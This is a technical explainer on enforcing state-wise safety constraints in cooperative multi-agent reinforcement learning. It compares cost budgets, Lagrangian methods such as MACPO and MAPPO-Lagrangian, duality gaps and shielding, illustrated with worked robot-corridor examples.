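# Enforcing state-wise safety constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning while preserving reward

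## What it means for a constraint to hold in every state

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in shared surroundings, and in the cooperative case they all receive the same reward. The usual examples are warehouse robots, delivery drones and cars at a junction. There are also things each of these teams must never do, such as putting two drones in the same place. A state-wise safety constraint is a requirement of this kind that the agents must satisfy at every time step of a run, so good behaviour on average does not make up for a single violation.

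Safety alone is often easy to achieve. For example, a team of delivery robots can avoid collisions by never moving, but then it delivers nothing. It is harder to satisfy the constraint in every state while giving up no more reward than the constraint requires.

### The cooperative Markov game

The standard model for one agent is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. It has states x, actions u, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(x, u). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A policy π is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the agent's action from what it observes. Learning is a search for the policy with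 the largest expected total discounted reward.

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) uses a version with n agents, each with its own set of actions. At every time step all agents act at once, and the tuple u = (u₁, …, uₙ) is their joint action. A function f maps the current state x and the joint action to the next state, and the agents share one reward r(x, u). The paper adds a constraint function h that assigns a number to each state. If h(x) ≤ 0 means safe (Li and Azizan use the opposite sign), several requirements can be combined into one as h(x) = max{h₁(x), h₂(x), …}. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own hᵢ and takes the maximum over agents, so a state is unsafe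 if any agent is unsafe.

Treating the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions makes the number of possible actions grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million, at every step. The agents also rarely observe the full state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the general problem, in which each agent can use only the history of its own observations. Solving this problem exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the same problem with one agent and a fully visible state takes polynomial time.

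The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for cooperative agents. During training, a critic network, which may take in the full state and every agent's action, estimates the value Q(x, u₁, …, uₙ) of the joint action. After training, the critic is discarded and each agent draws its action from πᵢ(· | oᵢ), where oᵢ is its own observation. Amato remarks that nobody has defined the idea formally, and counts as centralised anything that training uses and execution lacks. This matters for safety because a program can inspect and judge the joint action during training, but nothing does so at execution unless a designer adds a component for the purpose or lets the agents communicate.

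### A budget on average, or a limit at every step

Most methods in the field do not impose h(x) ≤ 0 at every step. As Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found, they mostly work with accumulated cost. Each step carries a safety cost c, for instance 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if not, and the expected total over a run has to stay below a threshold d. This is the cost budget, and the model that contains it goes by the name of constrained Markov decision process:

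$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The state-wise problem has the same objective and a different second half:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_t)\le 0\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0.$$

Suppose the budget allows an average of 5 unsafe steps per run, without discounting. A joint policy that takes exactly 5 unsafe steps in every run meets it. So does one that takes none in 95 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other 5, because 5 × 100 / 100 = 5. The budget doesn't distinguish between these policies, and both violate the state-wise constraint because they enter unsafe states.

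Other kinds of constraint do distinguish the two policies, but they don't all favor the same one. If at most 5% of runs may contain any unsafe step, the second policy is acceptable and the first is not. The result is reversed if no run may ever contain more than 5 unsafe steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers seven such formulations and proves how they relate. One result is that the chance that a run is ever unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per run therefore guarantees that at most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step, while a budget of 5 gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a suitable choice of cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, but the two problems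 are not equivalent.

Discounting loosens the budget further. At γ = 0.99, a run of 100 consecutive unsafe steps that begins at step 500 adds about 0.4 to the discounted total, less than the 1 added by a single unsafe step at the start.

With a threshold of zero, the two problems are equivalent in theory. Zhang and colleagues define c(x) = max{0, h(x)}, which is never negative, so its expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero. But Gu and colleagues warn that a zero threshold can lead to poor reward, and Zhang and colleagues attribute unstable training to its effect on the Lagrange multiplier, a learned weight on constraint violation.

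Budgets are still popular for good reasons. Reward minus a weighted cost is itself a reward, so ordinary algorithms apply, and Kushwaha and colleagues show that a linear program finds the optimum for a finite problem with a known model. A budget also suits harms that accumulate over many steps, such as battery drain and wear. But a single collision is harmful, and a robot arm can break the first time it exceeds a torque limit. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. This constraint depends on the current state, and the robot can't make up for dropping the glass by acting safely at other steps.

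Requiring safety in every state can lower the best achievable reward, whatever algorithm is used. Every policy that never enters an unsafe state also meets any budget on unsafe steps, but a policy that meets a budget may still enter unsafe states. The state-wise constraint therefore allows a smaller set of policies, and the best reward among them is at most equal to the best reward under the budget. Wachi and colleagues report that it is usually lower. Any further loss of reward comes from the method and is worth trying to reduce.

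### How strong the promise is, and when it begins

"Safe at every step" can still mean several things once chance enters, whether through the surroundings or through policies that randomise.

Under the weakest reading, the average of h(xₜ) over runs must be at most 0 at every step t. Low values at one step can't offset a violation at another, but safe runs can still offset unsafe ones at the same step. For example, let h be a car's speed minus the speed limit. If the car drives 10 km/h below the limit in nine runs out of ten and 50 km/h above it in the tenth, the average is −4 km/h and the constraint holds.

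An almost-sure constraint closes that gap by requiring that h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at all steps with probability one. A stronger requirement is that no possible path breaks the constraint, whatever its probability. For finite states and actions the two are equivalent, because a violation happens after finitely many steps and any path the model permits up to that step has positive probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) uses this equivalence to compute how much damage an agent must be prepared to absorb after an action, considering at each step the worst next state that could occur, however unlikely.

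The almost-sure and every-path readings differ in continuous spaces, because a gust of exactly one given strength has probability zero. The more practical difference is that an almost-sure claim covers only events that have positive probability in the model under the policies in question. A claim about every path can cover a whole set of disturbances, or every action another agent might choose from a list, without assigning them probabilities. Li and Azizan, like Zhang and colleagues, avoid the issue by assuming deterministic transitions, so with deterministic policies each starting state has exactly one path.

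When a safety guarantee takes effect matters as much as how strong it is. Zhao and colleagues organize their survey of single-agent methods around this question. Some methods guarantee safety only after learning has converged. They use soft penalties to guide the policy and accept violations during training. Others require every intermediate policy to be safe, including the first. One way is to define in advance a set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe, and to return the policy to that set whenever it leaves. The set is typically defined with a control barrier function (a function of the state whose rate of change is constrained to keep the system inside a safe set). Another way is to start from a policy already known to be safe and expand the permitted region as evidence accumulates.

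Safety during training requires knowledge of the system that is often unavailable. ShieldNN, one of the methods in the survey, has a proven safety filter, but only for one simplified model of how a car steers. The implicit safe set algorithm doesn't need equations for the dynamics. It uses a simulator to predict the result of one step and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, so the simulator must be accurate. A successor learns the dynamics from data and reaches zero violations during training, but it has to sample the state space on a grid, which becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. Zhao and colleagues find across the field that weaker assumptions let a method scale to more systems but remove the safety guarantee.

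Enforcing safety during training also lowers reward. An agent that must be safe from its first step explores only a slowly growing region and may never find the best behaviour. When a filter overrides an action, the reward that follows comes from a different action than the one the policy proposed, which makes it harder for the policy to improve. If training takes place in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, there is little reason to accept these drawbacks, and it is usually sensible to guarantee safety only after training. That is a poor choice for planetary exploration or medical treatment, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives as cases that require almost-sure safety even while the agent learns.

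### Safe now and already lost

All of this assumes that the agents can satisfy the constraint. From some states they cannot, even though they have not yet violated it.

Suppose two point robots drive towards each other at 2 m/s each in a single-lane corridor. Once a second, each robot either holds its speed or brakes at 1 m/s², and neither can reverse. Let g be the gap between them in metres and h(x) = −g, so h(x) ≤ 0 as long as they have not collided. In this model, the points pass through each other after a collision, and a positive h measures how far they have passed each other. A robot at 2 m/s needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop, so the pair needs 4 m to stop without colliding.

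| Gap at start | What the robots do | h at 0 s | h at 1 s | h at 2 s | h at 3 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | both brake | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | collision after 1 s |
| 5 m | both brake | −5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | both stop, 1 m apart |
| 5 m | one brakes, one holds | −5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 | collision after about 1.5 s |
| 5 m | both hold | −5 | −1 | 3 | 7 | collision after 1.25 s |

When the robots are 3 m apart, h is well below zero, but they can no longer avoid a collision. Braking can only reduce their impact speed from 2 m/s each to 1 m/s each. At 5 m, they can avoid a collision only if both brake at once.

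Control theorists call this the problem of feasibility. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a car that follows another too fast. The car will not collide in the next instant, but its brakes are too weak to prevent a collision later. Checking only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. If the corridor robots checked only that the next state is safe, then at 5 m apart they could both hold their speed, since one second later they would still be 1 m apart, but by then they would need 4 m to stop. Yang and colleagues show the same failure in an emergency-braking task, where a controller that plans five steps ahead starts braking as hard as it can only when the violation is already unavoidable.

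The states worth staying in form a controlled invariant set: a set of safe states from which some joint policy can keep the system safe for ever. In the corridor the largest such set has a simple formula. With speeds v₁ and v₂, it contains the states in which

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{v_1^2+v_2^2}{2},$$

because full braking by both robots uses up exactly the distance on the right. Yang and colleagues prove the general statement that the largest feasible region contains precisely the states from which at least one policy satisfies h(x) ≤ 0 for ever.

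A particular policy can usually maintain safety from fewer states than the best possible policy. Suppose both robots travel at 2 m/s and brake only once the gap has shrunk to 3.5 m. They will eventually violate the constraint from any starting distance, even 100 m, where a better policy would have ample time to brake. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, which depends only on the present state, from a feasible set, which depends on the policy. According to Yang and colleagues, a learning agent's feasible set typically starts small and grows during training. A larger feasible set also tends to help reward, because a policy can use an optimal route only if it can travel it safely.

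### The worst value still to come

To decide whether a state is lost under a joint policy π, one needs the worst value of h that will occur from that state onward. That number is the constraint-value function:

$$V(x;\pi)=\max_{t\ge 0} h(x_t),\qquad x_0=x.$$

A state is safe forever under π exactly when V(x; π) ≤ 0. This single condition on the present state replaces an infinite number of conditions on future states. There is still one condition for each starting state, however, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a continuous state space has infinitely many starting states.

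Nobody has to simulate the whole future to compute V, because the worst value from now on is either the present value or the worst value from the next state on:

$$V(x)=\max\{h(x),\,V(x')\},$$

where x′ is the state that follows x under π. Take the 3 m start with both robots braking and work backwards. After two seconds they are at rest with h = 1, nothing changes any more, and V = 1. One second earlier h = 0, so V = max{0, 1} = 1. At the start h = −3 and V = max{−3, 1} = 1. The present value of h looks harmless and V is positive. From 5 m with both braking the same calculation gives V = −1, which is the metre they have to spare.

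Ordinary value functions in reinforcement learning add up rewards, and this one takes a maximum. The change causes a technical difficulty. If a learning algorithm starts with the guess V = 10 everywhere, the recursion returns max{h(x), 10} = 10 for every state where h is below 10, and the wrong guess never goes away. Li and Azizan therefore multiply the right-hand side by a safety discount factor γₕ slightly below 1 (with signs converted):

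$$V(x)=\gamma_h\max\{h(x),\,V(x')\}.$$

This version provably has exactly one solution, and repeated application converges to it. The sign of V still separates safe states from lost ones, but its size means less than before. With γₕ = 0.9, the 3 m start has a value of about 0.73. The 5 m start and every other start from which the robots stay safe have a value of 0, because the discount shrinks a distant safety margin to zero. A common variant adds a term (1 − γₕ)h(x), which gives two robots at rest 1 m apart a value of −1 again.

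### Safety belongs to the joint policy

At a gap of 7 m the robots have some choice. Braking from now on costs a robot 2 m, and holding its speed for one more second first costs it 4 m. If both brake from the next second onward whatever they do now, they end up with these gaps:

| | Robot 2 brakes now | Robot 2 holds for a second |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 brakes now | 3 m | 1 m |
| Robot 1 holds for a second | 1 m | −1 m (collision) |

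Whether robot 1 can safely hold its speed depends on what robot 2 does. Li and Azizan therefore define an agent's safe actions as a function of all the other agents' actions. At 7 m, robot 1 can safely brake or hold if robot 2 brakes, but must brake if robot 2 holds. At 5 m, robot 1 has no safe action if robot 2 holds.

Certifying each agent separately therefore does not ensure that they are safe together. Suppose that in one trained pair robot 1 brakes at 7 m and robot 2 holds, and that in another pair the roles are reversed. Both pairs are safe, but robot 1 from the second pair and robot 2 from the first would collide because neither brakes. Randomising does not help either. If each robot independently brakes at 7 m with probability one half, the average final gap is 1 m, so the constraint holds in expectation, but a quarter of the runs end in a collision.

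Zhang and colleagues show that the constraint-value function splits into one part per agent, V(x; π) = maxᵢ Vᵢ(oᵢ; π), where Vᵢ is the worst value of agent i's hᵢ and takes only that agent's observation as input. This helps during execution because each agent can track its own part. But every Vᵢ still depends on the joint policy π, so robot 1's value is correct for the partner it trained with and can be badly wrong for another.

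The 7 m table also shows where reward is lost. Two robots with no information about each other's plans must both brake to be sure of satisfying the constraint, even though one of them could have kept its speed for another second. Centralised training can decide in advance which robot keeps its speed, so they don't need to communicate during execution as long as both act as trained.

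## Cost budgets and Lagrange multipliers: MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and their limits

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm of that name, MACPO, along with MAPPO-Lagrangian and a benchmark for testing both. Most later work on safe multi-agent reinforcement learning compares its methods with these two algorithms.

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both enforce cost budgets. Each agent i incurs a cost cᵢ(x, uᵢ) at every step, and the expected discounted total of these costs, Cᵢ(π), must not exceed a budget dᵢ. The agents share one reward, with expected discounted total J(π). An agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action, but its action also affects the next state and can therefore change other agents' later costs. For example, a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone may still disrupt traffic and endanger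 other cars soon afterwards.

### How MACPO updates one agent at a time

MACPO works with the advantage of a joint action, A(x, u). This is the extra total reward the team can expect if it takes u now instead of acting as its current policies usually do. With the agents in any fixed order, the advantage splits into one term per agent:

$$A(x,u_1,\dots,u_n)=A_1(x,u_1)+A_2(x,u_1,u_2)+\dots+A_n(x,u_1,\dots,u_n).$$

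The term Aₖ is how much agent k's action changes the expected return when the actions of agents 1 to k − 1 are already fixed and the remaining agents follow their current policies. Suppose two robots are in a state where the expected return is 10 under their current policies. If robot 1 drives and robot 2 acts as usual, the expected return is 12, and if robot 2 drives as well, it is 11. Then A₁ = 2 and A₂ = −1, and their sum is the joint advantage, 11 − 10 = 1. The intermediate values always cancel, so the formula holds for any reward function.

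At each iteration, MACPO puts the agents in a random order. The first agent looks for a new policy with a high average A₁. The second does the same for A₂, given the first agent's new policy, and so on. An agent can always keep its old policy, which has an average advantage of zero, so no agent has to make the sum worse. Simultaneous updates can make it worse. In the corridor at a gap of 7 m, each robot could learn that holding its speed is better because the other one brakes, and then both would hold.

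The agents estimate these advantages from states that the old policies visited, but new policies visit different states. MACPO therefore penalises large policy changes. Let D be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between an agent's old and new action probabilities in any state. The penalty is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage times D. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 39,600, so the theory allows only tiny steps.

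For the costs, Gu and colleagues state a similar bound on what happens when the joint policy changes from π to π̄:

$$C_i(\bar\pi)\;\le\; C_i(\pi)+L_i(\bar\pi_i)+\nu_i\sum_{k=1}^{n}D(\pi_k,\bar\pi_k).$$

Here Lᵢ is the average cost advantage of agent i's new policy, and νᵢ is the factor from the reward penalty, computed with cost advantages instead of reward advantages. Each agent considers only policies that keep the right-hand side within its own budget, and it changes its policy no more than the other agents' remaining budgets allow. By the theorem, if the first joint policy is within every budget, all later ones are too, and the expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next.

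The proof of the cost bound has a gap. Lᵢ and νᵢ measure only how agent i's own action changes its expected cost, averaged over what the other agents did under their old policies. Suppose robot 1's actions have no effect, but robot 2 can drive into it, and robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 after a collision. Then L₁ and ν₁ are both zero, so the inequality implies that robot 1's expected cost can't rise, even though robot 2 can learn to hit it in every run. The bound is correct if the agents' actions never affect each other's costs, or if the cost advantage covers the joint action, as the reward advantage does. In the second case, every agent has to account for every other agent's constraint.

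Even with that repair, the guarantee is of little use for a state-wise constraint. A budget enforces h(x) ≤ 0 in every state only if it is zero, and a policy that meets a zero budget has no slack. MACPO limits each agent's step to the other agents' remaining slack divided by ν, so the permitted step is zero. For example, delivery robots that start with a safe policy of staying still would never learn to deliver anything.

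The practical version of MACPO is looser than the one in the theorem. It replaces the largest divergence over all states with an average over sampled states, and limits that average to 0.0065 in the main benchmark. It then solves an approximate problem in which the reward and costs are linear and the divergence is quadratic. The solution can violate the real constraint, in which case MACPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

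Zhao, Yang and colleagues reported in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023) that MACPO's updates often become infeasible and that the recovery steps waste samples. Their method, MAFOCOPS, first computes the best updated policy without requiring it to be a neural network, then trains the network to imitate it. This avoids MACPO's computationally intensive matrix operations, but the method still uses cost budgets.

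### MAPPO-Lagrangian puts a price on violations

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the agent-by-agent order and replaces the constrained optimisation with a price. Each agent i has a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and maximises its reward advantage minus λᵢ times its cost advantage. After each policy step, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda_i+\alpha\,e_i\},$$

where eᵢ is the estimated amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget (up to a scale factor) and α is a learning rate. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. To keep policy changes small, the algorithm uses the clipping rule of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method. An agent gains nothing further from changing the probability of an action by more than 20%.

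MAPPO-Lagrangian needs much less computation than MACPO and is easier to program. It has no safety guarantee for intermediate policies, and Zhao and colleagues note that nobody knows whether it satisfies any worst-case bound on violations.

### Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo

The benchmark extends an existing set of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where each agent controls part of a single robot body. In HalfCheetah 2x3, for example, two agents control three joints each of a two-legged runner and share a reward for running. Gu and colleagues added walls, moving obstacles and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode.

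| Task | A step is unsafe if | Budget used by Gu and colleagues | Budget used by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 0.2 | 50 |
| ManyAgent Ant | the robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 1 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | the robot is within 9 m of a moving obstacle | 5 | 30 |

None of these budgets is zero. Because the formal definition discounts costs, even the strictest budget, 0.2, allows one unsafe step in every run at γ = 0.99 if it comes after about step 160.

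In the original experiments, with five random seeds per task, both algorithms started from unsafe policies and soon reduced the cost to zero on the Ant, ManyAgent Ant and HalfCheetah tasks. On another task, in which two robot arms put a peg into a hole, the cost was almost zero under a budget of 30. MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's took longer to settle. Gu and colleagues attribute the delay to MAPPO-Lagrangian taking only five gradient steps per update. The three unconstrained algorithms in the comparison violated the constraints heavily.

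The evidence on reward is more limited, because the paper shows learning curves but no table of final rewards. Neither safe algorithm earned more reward than HAPPO, an unconstrained relative of MACPO that also updates agents in sequence, on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the comparison with MAPPO is better evidence of how well MAPPO had learned the tasks than of how much reward is lost by enforcing safety.

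Zhao and colleagues reran the comparison with much larger budgets, set to half the cost that unconstrained algorithms incurred after a million samples. All the safe algorithms stayed within these budgets, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed separate settings for different groups of tasks, while one group of settings was enough for the other two. In a harder task with simulated robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed high for a while and then dropped suddenly, along with its reward.

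### Why the multiplier only grows at a zero threshold

To turn a state-wise constraint into a budget, one can add up the violations along a run and require the total to be zero:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\max\{0,h(x_t)\}\le 0.$$

The multiplier method then looks for the solution of

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\; J(\pi)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\max\{0,h(x_t)\}.$$

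Zhang and colleagues show that λ can never fall when the budget is 0. The update raises λ in proportion to the sum, and no term of the sum can be negative, so a run with a violation increases λ and a run without one leaves it unchanged. With a budget of 5, a sum of 2 would be three units below budget and λ would fall, but with a budget of 0 the same sum raises λ.

The policy's gradient has two parts, one from the reward and one from the violations, and the second is proportional to λ. With a learning rate of 0.003 and an average total violation of 2, λ rises by 60 over 10,000 updates, so a violation of 0.1 then weighs as much as 6 units of reward. Learning becomes erratic because any batch of runs that contains a violation produces a very large policy update, while other batches produce ordinary ones. If λ has overshot, the agents stay too cautious because λ cannot decrease.

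The official MAPPO-Lagrangian code avoids this growth because it barely changes the multiplier: Zhang and colleagues found that its learning rate is 10⁻⁷. At that rate, if the expected cost stays 10 over budget, λ needs a million updates to rise by 1. The MAPPO-Lagrangian paper lists a rate of 10⁻³ and a starting value of 0.78, but its pseudocode resets λ to zero for every agent at every iteration. The code, the listed settings and the pseudocode therefore give three different versions of the method.

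With a rate of 10⁻⁷, λ is in effect a fixed penalty that somebody chose in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried two starting values in their own version of the algorithm. Starting at 1 generally gave good task performance with frequent violations, and starting at 5 gave safety with poor performance. In a task where three robots had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, the robots that started with λ = 1 left one of the team behind, and those that started with λ = 5 ignored the goals entirely. Raising the learning rate to 0.003, the lowest value at which the algorithm did not ignore the constraint, made training unstable. When MAPPO-Lagrangian looks reckless or timid in a later comparison, the cause may be little more than its starting value. (Zhang and colleagues' own alternative, the epigraph form, adds its extra variable to the objective instead of multiplying by it.)

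### The duality gap

A positive budget lets the multiplier fall again, but a multiplier method may still not solve the original problem, which is to find the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The method instead solves the dual problem, in which it finds the best policy for a given multiplier and then adjusts the multiplier. The optimal value of the dual problem is at least as high as that of the original, and the difference is the duality gap. If the gap is positive, the multiplier that solves the dual problem need not lead to a policy that solves the original one.

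*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a single agent. In a finite problem, some policy achieves any mixture of two policies' state-action visit frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is therefore convex, and the problem is a linear program.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this fails for teams whose members choose their actions independently. Independence adds quadratic equations to the linear program, so the set of achievable frequencies is no longer convex.

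Suppose two robots carrying a beam earn 1 if they choose the same one of two doors and 0 otherwise, and each door may take at most 60% of the traffic on average. With a shared coin, they can both take door A on heads and door B on tails, so they always earn 1 and each door takes 50% of the traffic. Without the coin, they do best by each choosing door A with probability 0.6, which earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, or 0.48 less. Lagrange multipliers on the door limits don't help. Whatever their values, both robots do best by taking the door with the lower multiplier, which then carries 100% of the traffic. As the multipliers adjust, the robots alternate between two policies that both break the constraint.

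Chen and colleagues construct an example with a gap of 3/4 in which the multiplier method produces a policy that violates the constraints at every iteration. They also prove a general bound on the violation, which is the sum of a term that shrinks as training goes on and a constant term equal to twice the gap.

They then propose an algorithm without multipliers. At each iteration, if a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, the agents reduce the violation; otherwise they improve the reward. In the example with the gap of 3/4, this algorithm gets close to the optimum from suitable starting policies. But it has its own error, which depends on how far the joint advantage differs from the sum of the agents' separate estimates. In a second example, the multiplier method finds the optimum in one iteration, while the new algorithm never satisfies the constraint from certain starting policies.

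A shared source of randomness removes the gap, because the team can then mix whole joint policies. This fits with *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), which proves there is no gap for teams with partial information when the set of permitted policies is convex.

Slater's condition, the common assumption that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, does not remove the duality gap. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) relies on this condition for a zero gap while restricting the agents to independent policies. The two robots satisfy the condition, since choosing doors at random puts 50% of the traffic through each, and they satisfy the paper's other assumptions too, but the gap is still 0.48. The argument for a zero gap is therefore incomplete. The paper's method learns separate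 value estimates for reward and constraint, so a user can change the multiplier after training and compare trade-offs without training again. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, it limits expected totals.

A state-wise constraint does not always produce the gap. In a finite game where every agent sees the full state, a budget of zero rules out some joint actions in some states. At least one of the best remaining policies is deterministic, and independent agents can carry out any deterministic joint policy. Chen and colleagues show that a gap exists only if every optimal joint policy requires the agents to correlate their random choices, so there is no gap in this case. In these games, the gap can therefore arise only with a positive budget, but a zero budget makes the multiplier keep growing. Agents that see only part of the state may face both problems, because they may be unable to carry out the best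 deterministic policy.

### Two single-agent repairs

State-wise constrained policy optimisation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2023, limits the highest cost at any step of a run instead of the total cost. Because the usual theory deals with sums, the method includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only the increase when a step exceeds it. If the costs in a run are 0, 2, 1, 3 and 0, the increases are 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 3. An ordinary single-agent trust-region method can then handle the constraint.

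The guarantee bounds the expected maximum cost at each iteration. Many safe steps therefore can't offset one very dangerous step in the same run, but safe runs can still offset unsafe ones, as they can under an ordinary budget. A limit of zero would prevent this, but it would also leave no slack for a guaranteed step, as in MACPO.

In a team, the state would need to include a running maximum for each agent's cost. Each agent could track its own maximum, but whether its cost exceeds that maximum often depends on the other agents' actions. An agent-by-agent version would therefore need cost advantages for the joint action, which MACPO lacks.

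The second repair keeps the multiplier and gives every state its own. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious where there is no danger and too bold where there is. Its method, ALaM, trains a neural network λ(x) that outputs a multiplier for each state. Earlier multiplier networks oscillated badly, partly because an update for one state also changes the output for its neighbours. ALaM computes a target for each state,

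$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\},$$

and fits the network to these targets by regression. F(x) is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from x onward, and ρ is the weight of an additional penalty on the square of the violation. The penalty acts at once, while the multipliers take time to catch up.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method settles on is safe and optimal. The proof assumes that optimisation is exact, the reward is concave in the policy, and F is convex in the policy. Neural-network policies do not generally satisfy the concavity and convexity conditions, and the paper acknowledges that the usual workaround is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

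On eight single-agent Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost and oscillated much less than an earlier multiplier network. The learned multipliers also make physical sense, since they rise around an obstacle as the agent moves faster and needs more distance to brake.

In these experiments, though, the constraint was F(x) ≤ 0.1, so a state could satisfy it with a one-in-ten chance that the next step is unsafe. The stated reason for the tolerance is to prevent excessive caution, but it also allows λ(x) to decrease. With a tolerance of zero, the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, because F is never negative.

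A multi-agent version could train one multiplier network on the full state and discard it after training, which suits centralised training with decentralised execution. The harder problem is that F depends on the joint policy. When one agent changes its behaviour, the multipliers that the others have learned from may be wrong, even in states where nothing else has changed. The convexity assumption is also harder to defend, because mixing two joint policies of independent agents generally requires shared randomness.

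## Blocking unsafe joint actions with shields

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian change what agents learn, but during training the environment still carries out whatever joint action they choose. A shield sits between the agents and the environment and blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. It can enforce a state-wise constraint from the first training step, when the policies are still close to random. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding from single agents to teams.

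*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to attach a shield. A pre-shield restricts the agent's choice to safe actions, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a post-shield.

### From a safety rule to a shield

The running example has a blue and an orange robot in a row of six cells. At each step, each robot moves left, moves right or stays. Let d be blue's cell number minus orange's, so d = −1 when blue is in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. The robots must never share a cell or drive through each other.

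The designer first writes this rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. With □ for "always" and blue's action listed first in each joint action u, the rule is

$$\Box\,\neg\Big(d=0\;\vee\;\big(d=-1\,\wedge\,u\in\{(\text{stay, left}),(\text{right, left}),(\text{right, stay})\}\big)\Big),$$

plus a mirror-image clause for d = 1. The logic can also express rules that depend on the past, for example that one robot may not enter a loading bay until the other has left it.

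A program then translates the rule into a finite automaton. The automaton has a limited number of states, reads one observation and one joint action per step, and enters a rejecting state as soon as the run breaks the rule. For the loading bay, it needs an "occupied" state, a "free" state and a rejecting state. The automaton's current state records the part of the past that the rule depends on. If we include the automaton's state in the state x and set h(x) to 1 in rejecting states and 0 elsewhere, even a rule about the past takes the usual form h(x) ≤ 0.

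A second automaton is an abstract model of the environment. In the example, it describes only how joint actions change d. Taking (left, right) at d = −1, for instance, leads to d = −3. The model leaves out rewards and everything else irrelevant to safety, so it is too coarse for planning a route, and the robots still have to learn their task.

Together, the two automata define a game between the environment and the team. In each turn, the environment produces an observation that the model allows, and the team then chooses a joint action. The team wins if the game never reaches a rejecting state. The game assigns no probabilities to the environment's moves, so a winning strategy is safe on every path in the model.

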